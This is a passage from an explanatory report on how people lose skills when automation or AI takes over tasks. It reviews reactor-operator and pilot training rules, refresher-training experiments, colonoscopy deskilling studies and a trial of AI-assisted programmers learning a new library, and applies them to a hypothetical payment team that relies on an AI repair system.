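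Operators who fall short must complete at least 40 hours of shift work under a licensed operator, in the position to which they will return. Those hours must include a tour of the whole plant and all required shift handovers. A representative of the plant then certifies that their qualifications are current. For reactors that do not generate power, such as research reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations sets a minimum of four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours after a lapse.

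Every operator also goes through a requalification programme, which lasts up to two years and starts again as soon as it ends. It includes lectures, practice at the controls and a written examination. Operators must also pass an operating test each year, showing they can perform a broad sample of the actions their job requires.

The rules list 27 operations and events that operators must practise, 12 of them every year. The yearly list includes major emergencies, such as the loss of reactor cooling water, electrical power or the water supply to the steam generators. It also includes ordinary jobs done by hand, such as starting the reactor, shutting it down and changing its power by at least 10% with manual control of the rods that regulate the chain reaction. Operators have few chances to do these jobs at a plant that runs steadily for months, so they have to practise them in the simulator.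 The other 15 items, required every two years, include a failed nuclear instrument, control rods that will not move, and a malfunction in an automatic system that affects the chain reaction.

That last event is closest to the payment team's problem, because the operators have to recognise that the automatic system itself is at fault. It is on the two-year list, so an operator might practise it only three times during a six-year licence.

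Operators may take part in an exercise on the list without working the controls themselves, and senior operators get credit for directing others. With the NRC's approval, a plant can also replace the list with its own programme if that programme follows a "systems approach to training". The plant must analyse the job, set goals for what trainees should be able to do, design training to meet them, test the trainees, and revise the training according to how people perform at work. Gan and Gan write that requalification includes annual practice of specified abnormal events, which is accurate for the yearly items at plants that use the list. A plant with its own programme may rehearse different events, but its operators must still pass the written examination and the annual test.

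Plants run tests and simulated emergencies on an approved simulator, usually one that reproduces a particular plant's control room and lets operators follow that plant's own procedures. Such a simulator is as realistic as Bainbridge wanted for practising fast responses, but the simulated emergencies still include only failures that somebody has foreseen.

Operators who perform poorly must take extra training. The plant normally writes and gives the tests, although the NRC can ask for copies or test the operators directly. The NRC last amended these requirements in December 2024. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal to rewrite many of the agency's other rules, and the parts it lists do not include operators' licences. The requirements could still change, because the NRC is working on other drafts under a 2025 presidential order to revise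 its regulations wholesale.

### What the training costs a plant

Because a reactor runs day and night, plants commonly employ more crews than the shifts require, so that one crew at a time can spend a week in training while the others run the plant. The rules do not specify how many hours of training operators need or how many crews a plant must employ.

The number of crews determines how much time each one spends in training. If five crews take turns, each trains one working week in five, or about 400 hours of a 2,000-hour year. With six crews, it is one week in six, or about 330 hours. These figures are only illustrations, but both are far above the legal minimum for work on shift, which is 224 or 240 hours a year. The plant also has to build a simulator and update it as the real control room changes.

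If the payment team had five on-call engineers and copied this arrangement, one of them would always be away practising. The company would be paying for this practice just when the AI system seemed to let it manage with fewer engineers. A nuclear plant cannot cut the practice to save money, because its operators would lose the right to work.

It is harder to establish whether the expense produces skilled operators. Plants must keep the examinations, answers and evaluations until an operator's licence is due for renewal, but the rules do not require them to publish pass rates. A high pass rate would be hard to interpret, since the plant that writes the test also trains people to pass it. Inspectors can judge from the tests whether they are demanding, and a finding against a plant may reveal an easy test or poor record-keeping, but neither would show how its operators would handle a failure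 that the programme did not cover.

### Hours, tests and supervised returns

| | Airline pilots | Reactor operators |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter |
| Rehearsed failures | Hand-flown exercises, mostly every 24 months | 12 listed items a year and 15 more every two years, or an approved alternative |
| Test | Periodic checks, in which the FAA has allowed varying levels of automation | Operating test every year and a written examination in each programme |
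| Return after a lapse | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, including an engine failure | 40 supervised hours, including a tour of the plant |

Reactor operators have to do more than pilots, but the difference in hours exaggerates the difference in practice. A landing is brief, but the pilot does part of the job by hand. Operators spend most of a shift at a steady plant watching equipment that works, which keeps them up to date with the plant but gives them little practice at recovering it. They get that practice in a simulator. If the payment company copied only the shift requirement, its engineers could spend 60 hours a quarter approving the AI system's repairs and never make one themselves.

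Neither system includes a fully unaided test. Reactor operators are tested with the control room's normal automation, except where a scenario makes some of it fail, which is reasonable because nobody would ever run a plant entirely by hand. The closest pilots come to an unaided test is the compulsory departure and arrival flown by hand. The audit shows that test designers have to specify which aids are off, because people who want a good grade will use any the rules allow.

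The two industries also treat a lapse in practice differently. A returning pilot has to handle an engine failure in front of someone who can refuse to certify him, which tests whether he still has the skill. A returning reactor operator spends a working week beside colleagues and learns what has changed in the plant, which a simulator exercise would not teach. A payment engineer back from six months' leave would need both. She could spend some days with a colleague reviewing what the AI system had changed, then repair an unfamiliar fault with the AI system switched off before going back on call.

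### Whether the required amount is enough

Neither set of rules gives a basis for its numbers. Gan and Gan point out that the rules require a certain amount of practice and proficiency tests at fixed intervals, but what matters is whether people can still detect a given error unaided until help arrives. One way to calculate the minimum amount of practice would be to work backwards from that goal.

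The good safety records of airlines and nuclear plants do not show whether the required practice is enough, because serious failures are rare and reliable equipment deserves much of the credit. Some evidence suggests that the aviation minimum is too low for certain skills. Casner's pilots had presumably all met the 90-day requirement but still struggled to navigate without the computer, and some of Ebbatson's pilots flew poorly just after passing their annual check. These results do not show how much more practice the pilots needed, or whether more landings would have helped with navigation.

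The evidence on reactor operators is more encouraging but no more conclusive. In Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment, licensed crews handled failures no worse with more automation. Their heavy training may be the reason, but the experiment had no crews with less training for comparison.

Regulators could learn more about skill loss from people who fall out of practice. Check pilots now certify returning pilots once they meet the standard, but don't record how much skill they had lost. If check pilots also scored the first attempt, before any practice, the FAA could compare pilots who had been away for four months with those who had been away for eight or twelve. The pandemic would have been a good time to do this. Airlines were sending many pilots to the simulator because passengers had stopped flying, and the length of the pilots' absence had little to do with how well they flew.

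## Refresher training experiments: what kind of practice lasts, and for how long

The rules for pilots and reactor operators set minimum amounts of practice but include no explanation of the numbers. To base such numbers on evidence, a regulator or employer would need to know how fast an unused skill fades, what kind of refresher (a short practice or test after the initial training) slows the loss, and how often people need one. Psychologists have studied these questions mostly in laboratories, where they can teach everyone the same task and test them again after a set gap.

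### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 52 articles about people who learned a task and then stopped doing it. After removing extreme results, they had 178 comparisons covering 8,719 people. For each comparison, they divided the change in average score from the end of training to the end of the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A result of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation, which psychologists consider a large change.

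| Time without practice | Comparisons | Average change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

The loss was already large within a week. It does not grow steadily after that, because each row of the table covers different tasks and people, so the table is not a forgetting curve. Arthur and colleagues had hoped to fit one but decided that their data were too skewed. Half the comparisons come from gaps of a week or less, and only three come from gaps of more than a year, which matter most to an engineer who last repaired a system two years ago.

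The article's summary gives the loss after a year as 1.4 standard deviations, slightly more than its own table. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size means that the average person after the gap did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. The article's discussion instead says that the average person was performing at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound much smaller.

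Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. It fell by 1.00 on tasks scored for accuracy, compared with 0.32 on tasks scored for speed.

Arthur and colleagues offer a reason for each difference. Some researchers had expected cognitive skills to last longer because people can rehearse them mentally. The meta-analysis excluded studies with mental rehearsal, so it shows how well cognitive skills last without it. As for accuracy, people often stop making errors long before they have finished learning, so a trainer who stops at the first perfect attempt may mistake a fragile skill for a mastered one. Speed keeps improving after that point, which shows that there is more to learn.

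The two differences overlap, because cognitive tasks made up 95 of the 145 accuracy comparisons but only 14 of the 33 speed comparisons. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss comes from the type of task and how much from the way researchers scored it. Diagnosing a stuck payment queue is a cognitive task in which accuracy matters, so it belongs to the group with the greater loss in both comparisons.

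In the meta-analysis, skill declined less on tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as a preflight check, than on continuous tasks. This seems to contradict the pilot studies, in which students forgot procedures sooner than they forgot how to control the aircraft. Arthur and colleagues suspect that an imbalance in their data explains the result, because 85 of the 120 continuous tasks were cognitive, and skill on cognitive tasks fades faster.

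The biggest difference was between people tested in the place and manner in which they had trained, who lost 0.94 standard deviations, and people tested in a changed setting, who lost 2.07. This is a reason to hold drills with the screens, tools and alerts that engineers would use in a real failure. But only four comparisons, with 98 people, involved a changed setting.

### Starting up a simulated plant

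The meta-analysis measured skill loss without practice. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three ways of preventing that loss. Trainees had to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas, a job that plant operators do rarely. The simplest version has 13 steps to complete in a fixed order within three minutes, such as setting a valve to a given flow, waiting until a tank holds 200 litres, opening the next valve and switching on a heater. Trainees also had to record the level of another tank every 50 seconds, which measured their spare attention.

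Frank and Kluge ran three experiments with 80 engineering students in each. The first used the fixed sequence. In the second, the last steps depended on the temperatures of two heaters. In the third, trainees had to perform a second, shorter sequence alongside the main one when a certain tank became too full or too empty. The researchers excluded 14 of the 240 students because they had not produced enough gas during training.

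Everyone trained for two hours. A week later, three groups in each experiment spent about half an hour on a refresher:

- The practice group started the plant four times and could consult the manual.
- The skill-test group started it once, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The mental-rehearsal group did written exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding mistakes in a faulty sequence, but did not run the plant.

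The fourth group had no refresher. After another week, everyone started the plant without help, and the researchers scored the first attempt.

| First attempt, two weeks after training | Practice | Skill test | Mental rehearsal | No refresher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence: litres of gas | 207 | 135 | 113 | 83 |
| Fixed sequence: share of possible mistakes | 26% | 39% | 42% | 53% |
| Steps depend on heaters: litres of gas | 106 | 160 | 1 | 19 |
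| Steps depend on heaters: share of possible mistakes | 35% | 60% | 60% | 67% |
| Two sequences at once: litres of gas | 294 | 159 | 157 | 44 |
| Two sequences at once: share of possible mistakes | 35% | 48% | 43% | 64% |

Students without a refresher lost most of their skill in two weeks. Their output fell from 337 litres to 83 in the first experiment, from 396 to 19 in the second, and from 490 to 44 in the third. These falls are somewhat exaggerated, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best attempt in training with a single later attempt. The comparison between the groups does not have this bias.

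When Frank and Kluge combined the three experiments, they could compare only the share of mistakes, because the tasks differed in length and possible output. Students who had any refresher made significantly fewer mistakes than those who had none, and the practice group made significantly fewer than the skill-test group. The skill test had no significant advantage over mental rehearsal.

Frank and Kluge had reason to expect more from the test, because in classroom experiments with texts and word lists, students who take a test often remember more later than students who study the material again. Colleagues suggested to them that this benefit is less likely with a task that keeps changing while the person works on it. However, the practice group started the plant four times and the test group only once, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the kind of refresher from the effect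 of the amount of practice.

The results of the second experiment are less clear. The skill-test group produced the most gas, but the difference from the practice group was not statistically significant, and it made about as many mistakes as the mental-rehearsal group. Averaged together, the three refreshers were not significantly better than no refresher on either measure. Each group had about 20 students, many of whom produced no gas, so a few successful start-ups could change a group's average a great deal.

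Frank and Kluge conclude that no one refresher is best, but that a skill test may be the most worthwhile because it takes less time. However, they describe all three refreshers as taking about half an hour. A single start-up could certainly be shorter than four, so the claim may hold in a workplace, but these experiments do not show it. For a company that can spare the half hour, repeated practice has the better evidence.

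### Knowing the steps without being able to carry them out

Two experiments published in 2014, each with 68 people, tested refresher training on a simulated start-up procedure. In one, people either practised the procedure again or had to show they could do it. Both groups kept their skill, though showing it was more mentally demanding than practising. In the other, people either rehearsed the procedure mentally or took a written test on it. They kept their knowledge of the procedure, but their ability to perform it declined moderately.

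A written exercise makes people recall which valve comes next, but it does not make them notice that a tank has reached 200 litres, act before it overfills, and remember the other tank in the meantime. People usually start learning a complex skill by recalling facts with effort. With practice, they combine these facts into actions that need less and less conscious thought. They can lose this fluency while still remembering the facts, and then they have to work out each step under time pressure.

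Frank and Kluge add the theory that what people have learned stays in memory, but they lose access to it as other things they learn and recall compete with it. On this view, a refresher restores access, so it should exercise the kind of recall that people will need later. Recalling a list of steps on paper restores access to the list, but not necessarily to the skill of carrying out the steps.

This limits what a company can expect from tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a failure without touching the system. After a year of them, the payment engineers might correctly explain how to stop the AI system, empty the queue and restart payments, and their manager might reasonably believe they could do it. During a real failure, the engineer would have to find the right screen and type commands she last used two years ago, while watching whether the queue was growing. The manager would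 not discover this gap by asking questions, because the engineer knows the answers.

Talking may still be useful, since the mental-rehearsal groups made fewer mistakes than the groups with no refresher in all three later experiments, though Frank and Kluge did not test that comparison separately. Mental rehearsal failed most clearly in the second experiment, where the right steps depended on what the plant was doing and the mental-rehearsal group produced almost no gas. Google's Wheel of Misfortune gives more practice at such choices than the written exercises did. Teams could sensibly use talk to practise deciding what to do, and have people carry out the few procedures they must perform quickly.

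### Refreshers under social stress

An engineer who takes over during an outage often has managers watching. Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019), in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, tested whether a refresher still helps in such a situation. They taught the fixed 13-step start-up to 80 engineering students and analysed the results of 76. A week later, half of the students practised it four more times. Two weeks after training, half of each group did ten minutes of stressful tasks just before starting the plant again. They gave a mock job-application talk and counted backwards in steps of 17, on camera, in front of two unresponsive people in white coats. The others did similar tasks without an audience. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in the stressed groups' saliva samples.

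Stress did not reduce the amount of gas the students produced. On the first attempt, those who had a refresher averaged 276 litres under stress and 257 without it, roughly double the 150 and 127 averaged by those who had none.

Stress affected the second task instead. Students who had a refresher recorded the tank level all three times without stress and 2.4 times on average with it. Without a refresher, the averages were 2.1 for unstressed students and 1.6 for stressed ones. The refresher raised everyone's performance but did not stop stress from lowering it. An engineer whose directors are listening to the call may still repair the queue correctly but fail to notice that some customers are paying twice. A team could plan for this by assigning a second person to watch everything else.

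The students without a refresher did worse on the first two attempts at the start-up but had caught up by the third. So a refresher matters most when the first attempt counts. Engineers who can try a repair on a test copy first need a refresher less than engineers who must get it right on the live system.

The refresher made no difference to scores on a written knowledge test, but Kluge and colleagues gave the test after all five start-ups, which had probably reminded everyone of the procedure. Students with higher knowledge scores tended to produce more gas on their first attempt, but the correlation was 0.52, so knowledge accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in skill. Kluge and colleagues note that their students faced the stress before the task. In a real outage, the pressure continues while people work and may impair their performance more.

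### Practising alone and practising in a team

Recovering a large service usually takes several people, but most research on skill decay is about individuals. In *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) searched for work on skill decay from 2012 to mid-2024 and found 67 papers on individuals and three on teams.

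Their own experiment used a computer game about an explosion on an oil rig. Players rescue survivors and shut off oil valves by directing rig workers, helicopters and boats. In a team of three, each player controls one of these groups, while a solo player controls all three at once. The researchers trained 81 students, in 27 teams, for five hours over two days, and every student played both alone and in a team. The students returned after an average of 73 days.

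Teams scored higher than individuals throughout, with a maximum of 600 points for either. Team scores fell less when members played alone first on their return. The ten teams that began together dropped from 207 points to 114, while the 17 teams whose members each began with one ten-minute solo mission dropped from 234 to 199. Solo scores fell by about 54 points whether members played alone or together first.

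Arthur and colleagues explain that a solo player does all three jobs, and so relearns his teammates' jobs as well as his own. A team player practises only one job, which helps little with solo play. A warm-up effect is a less likely explanation, because playing in a team first did not improve solo scores. Still, the teams that began alone had already scored higher before the gap, and 27 teams is a small sample. The result is a good reason for the payment team to try an exercise that takes little effort. Before a joint exercise, each engineer could trace and repair a simple fault from end to end, including the parts that colleagues normally handle.

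The skill came back quickly. Solo players averaged 141 points before the gap, 86 on their return and 162 by their third mission. The teams went from 279 to 211 to 299. Both groups recovered within a two-hour session, which is consistent with the idea that people lose access to a skill more than the skill itself. Two hours is quick enough in a week-long recovery, where staff can relearn as they go, but relearning is expensive during an outage that costs money every minute.

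An earlier experiment by Arthur's group found much smaller losses on another complex game, 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations after eight weeks. One reason may be that people relearn the task during a long, complicated test, so the average score doesn't show a poor start. A company that scores its drills should therefore record the first few minutes separately.

### How often to practise

None of the plant experiments varied how often people practised. Each gave one refresher a week after training and tested people a week after that. In a 2019 randomized trial by Anderson and colleagues, health-care staff practised resuscitation every month, every three months, every six months or once a year, and those who practised monthly performed best at the end of the year. This is direct evidence that the yearly refresher many employers choose is too infrequent for at least one emergency skill.

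Resuscitation is a poor guide to diagnosis, though, because it consists largely of pressing on a chest at the right depth and speed, in nearly the same way each time. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022), in *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries*, reviewed 58 studies of complex cognitive skills and warn that findings on life support do not simply carry over to the skills people need to handle automated processes. They conclude that even minor refreshers can slow the loss of such skills, but that the best type depends on the task. If cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones, as the 1998 meta-analysis suggests, they may need refreshers more often than resuscitation does, but nobody can calculate the right interval from the resuscitation figure.

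Players of the oil-rig game returned after 40 to 169 days, and each additional day away was associated with a further loss of 0.6 points on average. An extra month therefore corresponded to a loss of about 18 points, a third of the 54 points that solo players lost overall. Skill apparently kept fading after the first six weeks, but not very fast. The gaps were not assigned at random, since students came back when the university timetable allowed, so this estimate of continued loss is not a basis for a refresher schedule.

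### Refreshers in chemical companies

German researchers have begun to try refreshers at work. Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025), in *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (roughly, "keeping skills through refreshers"), describe a project with chemical and pharmaceutical companies, which seldom have the compulsory refreshers common in aviation. In the first part of the project, researchers found that automation was eroding skills in chemical production, mainly because staff have less direct experience of the plant, and younger employees often never get the chance to build it up.

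At Merck, 24 trainee chemical technicians practised emergencies in virtual reality, including one in which a production container is about to explode. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) report in *What should I do now?* that the trainees made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios after the training. At Covestro, 45 staff played a teamwork game in three sessions during their shifts. Both groups rated their training positively.

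These studies show that a refresher can fit into a working week in a real plant, which no experiment with students could show. They are weaker evidence that it preserves skill. The trainees were still learning their trade, so some of their improvement may be new learning, and some may come from getting used to the simulator. The teamwork study measured awareness and reported use of team skills, which may not show how the trainees would act in an emergency. A manager choosing a format would learn more from a comparison of experienced operators with and without refreshers, months after the last session.

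### What does not carry over to a company

The gaps in the plant experiments lasted two weeks, while an engineer may go two years between serious failures. Frank and Kluge say that their results do not extend to gaps of months or years. The ranking of refreshers might change over such periods. Practising four start-ups in a row may prepare people well for a test a week later, while the benefit of a harder form of practice may last longer.

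The students were also beginners who had known the plant for two hours. An engineer with ten years of experience probably has more skill to lose and would relearn it faster. Experience does not prevent the loss entirely, and Frank and Kluge point out that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. After the AI system takes over the repairs, the payment engineers no longer spend time on that task, however long they stay in the job.

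A more serious difference is that the students always knew which procedure they would need. Even in the hardest version, they had learned every branch in advance, and the plant behaved as the manual described. They never had to discover that something was wrong or choose between explanations. The experiments are therefore a good guide to practising procedures a company can write down, such as disabling the AI system or moving payments to a backup, but much less useful for practising diagnosis.

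Finally, the simulated plant did not change between sessions, so trainees did best by remembering exactly what they had learned. A payment system changes every week, partly because the AI system changes it. An engineer who followed the old restart procedure from memory might empty a queue that now holds the only copy of the night's payments. Each refresher would have to use the current system and include time to unlearn steps that are no longer correct.

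## Doctors and programmers after AI took over part of the task

The students in the refresher experiments stopped doing the task altogether between sessions. People who work with AI usually keep doing part of the work themselves, so it is less obvious whether they lose skill. Two much-discussed studies have looked for such a loss, one among doctors who search the bowel for growths and one among programmers learning a new tool.

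### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's skill at this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Late in 2021, four centres in Poland installed an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. The centres were in a randomized trial in which the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

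*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in two periods of about three months, one before the AI system was introduced and one after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 27.6 years.

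Before they had AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed the same, but doctors find so few of them that the study could have missed a modest change.

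### What else could explain the fall

The days with AI were chosen at random, but the comparison of the months before and after the installation was not randomized, so anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, more were men, and more had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues reply that having more men and more sedation would normally raise the detection rate, and that they adjusted for age and sex. They had no record of why 37% of the patients had come, so they could not fully adjust for that.

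Workload is a harder objection to answer. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues concede that the increase could have distorted their result. They also had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their searching, so they cannot rule out that some were hurrying.

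The results with AI add to the doubt about whether AI caused the decline in unaided detection. Doctors using the system found an adenoma in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below their 28.4% rate before it was introduced. Yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points. Perhaps the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. But doctors who had stopped searching carefully would also do worse with AI on, so AI could still have caused the decline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit because the doctors in them did their unaided colonoscopies while getting used to AI.

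Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues had defended their short study periods in a similar way, arguing that experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons. By the same reasoning, it is just as hard to believe that the AI changed those skills. A change of habit is more plausible. The doctors may have come to expect the marks on the screen and looked less hard when there were none. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping. If so, the main problem was misplaced reliance rather than decayed skill, and an ordinary drill does little about that.

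In a letter published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that doctors whose AI reliably spots growths may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot show whether the doctors improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described the study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

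### Later studies that found no loss

The most direct test since then is a Norwegian study by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. It followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 mm or more.

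| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 is outside that range, so these doctors probably didn't decline that much, though a smaller decline may have gone undetected.

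The findings of both studies can be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors also practised unaided throughout the last phase, so they had time to recover from any early dip before the researchers calculated the average. And since the AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate, they may never have relied on it much.

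Another study followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years and also found no decline in their performance in colonoscopies done without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that doctors with high detection rates at the start improved in unassisted colonoscopies, while those with low rates did not change. The study's research team included developers of the AI system, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that over three years doctors may improve or get worse for reasons unrelated to AI. The editorial also attributes the Polish fall mainly to less experienced endoscopists, which cannot be right, since the Polish study included none. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI only in the Polish study.

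### Programmers learning a new library

The doctors already had the skill before they began using AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested what happens when people try to learn a new skill with AI available. They recruited 52 software developers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior in its summary of the trial.

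Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested finding errors in code, reading code and understanding the ideas behind Trio, but not writing code.

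The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but it is large and statistically significant on either figure. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to recovery skill. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the developers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them on their own.

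They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
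| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check their errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. The four who kept handing it their errors scored lowest and took longest. A payment engineer who pastes each alert into a chat window and applies whatever comes back works much like those four.

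These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working. Those who quickly understood Trio may have been more inclined to ask about concepts, so the questions may not have caused the understanding. Anthropic therefore makes no causal claim about the six patterns. Participants also took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. A commentator quoted by InfoQ (2026) correctly objected that the trial measures how people learn something new to them, not programming ability in general. This limits what the trial can show about engineers who already know their system.

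Other experiments found conflicting average effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation (2026)* describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, in which AI help made people do worse afterwards without it, mostly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mainly to people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. So AI can help or harm learning, and how much of the thinking people leave to it seems to matter more than whether they have it. In these experiments too, however, people chose how to use it.

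### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on medical training, distinguishes three ways skill can fail. Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse, and never-skilling is failing to acquire one that should have formed. Mis-skilling is acquiring a flawed skill that looks sound, for example by learning from an AI's wrong explanations.

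The clearest example of losing a skill comes from accountants. In Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher, described a study he published in 2018 of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Shen and Tamkin's developers are an example of not learning a skill in the first place, because they had no knowledge of Trio to lose.

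A drill suits the accountants, who once did the tasks by hand and would probably relearn them quickly, as the oil-rig players relearned their game. It does much less for a developer who let the AI write all her Trio code, because she never learned how the library handles errors. Half an hour under pressure with a broken program would mostly show her that she doesn't know what to do. She needs a training course, with instruction, simple problems before hard ones, and enough time to make mistakes and fix them.

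An engineer who has lost a skill and one who never learned it can fail a drill in the same way. Suppose two payment engineers both fail to trace a stuck payment. One repaired the system for years, and the other joined after the AI took over. Their manager could give each of them three or four more faults of similar difficulty, because the first attempt alone doesn't show the difference. If the first engineer improves sharply by the third fault, her skill had decayed and regular exercises should maintain it. If the second is still guessing, more drills are the wrong remedy.

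Mis-skilling is harder to catch. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who read misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who had no explanations, and their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. An exercise can expose such a misconception only if it includes a fault that the misconception would lead someone to repair incorrectly.

### Practice without AI

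Mori told Scientific American in June 2026 that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Doctors' remedies are mostly proposals. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and recording separately how well staff perform with and without it. In a second letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for trainees to have periodic sessions without AI and structured tests of competence. Neither letter reports a trial of these measures.

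The Polish study offers some indirect, discouraging evidence on AI-free days. In the second period, the system was off on certain dates, so the doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. That is more unaided work than most employers would allow, yet the detection rate on those days was lower than in the first period. Alternating days therefore did not prevent the fall if the AI caused it, and if the AI did not cause it, the study shows no problem for AI-free days to solve. The Norwegian doctors kept their detection rate after a long unbroken stretch without AI, but nobody has compared the two schedules in the same hospital, and the studies differ too much to compare the schedules from their results.

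A second idea is to require a minimum number of cases without AI, much as pilots must make three landings in 90 days. The Polish doctors averaged at least 34 colonoscopies each without AI in about three months, so a minimum below that would have changed nothing for the average doctor there. The study gives no basis for choosing a higher one.

A third remedy is to make people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they accept a machine's answer. Budzyń and colleagues propose that future studies examine cognitive forcing, and in their reply to the letters they say that behavioural research suggests it might help restore critical thinking. They give no results from colonoscopy, where committing first would be awkward because the AI's marks appear while the doctor is still looking. She would have to search each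 stretch of bowel with the AI hidden and then again with it showing, which would lengthen the examination. The payment engineers could do it more easily by writing down what they think caused a fault before they open the AI's report. This would give them regular practice at diagnosing real faults, but not at noticing them, since they learn of the fault when the report arrives.

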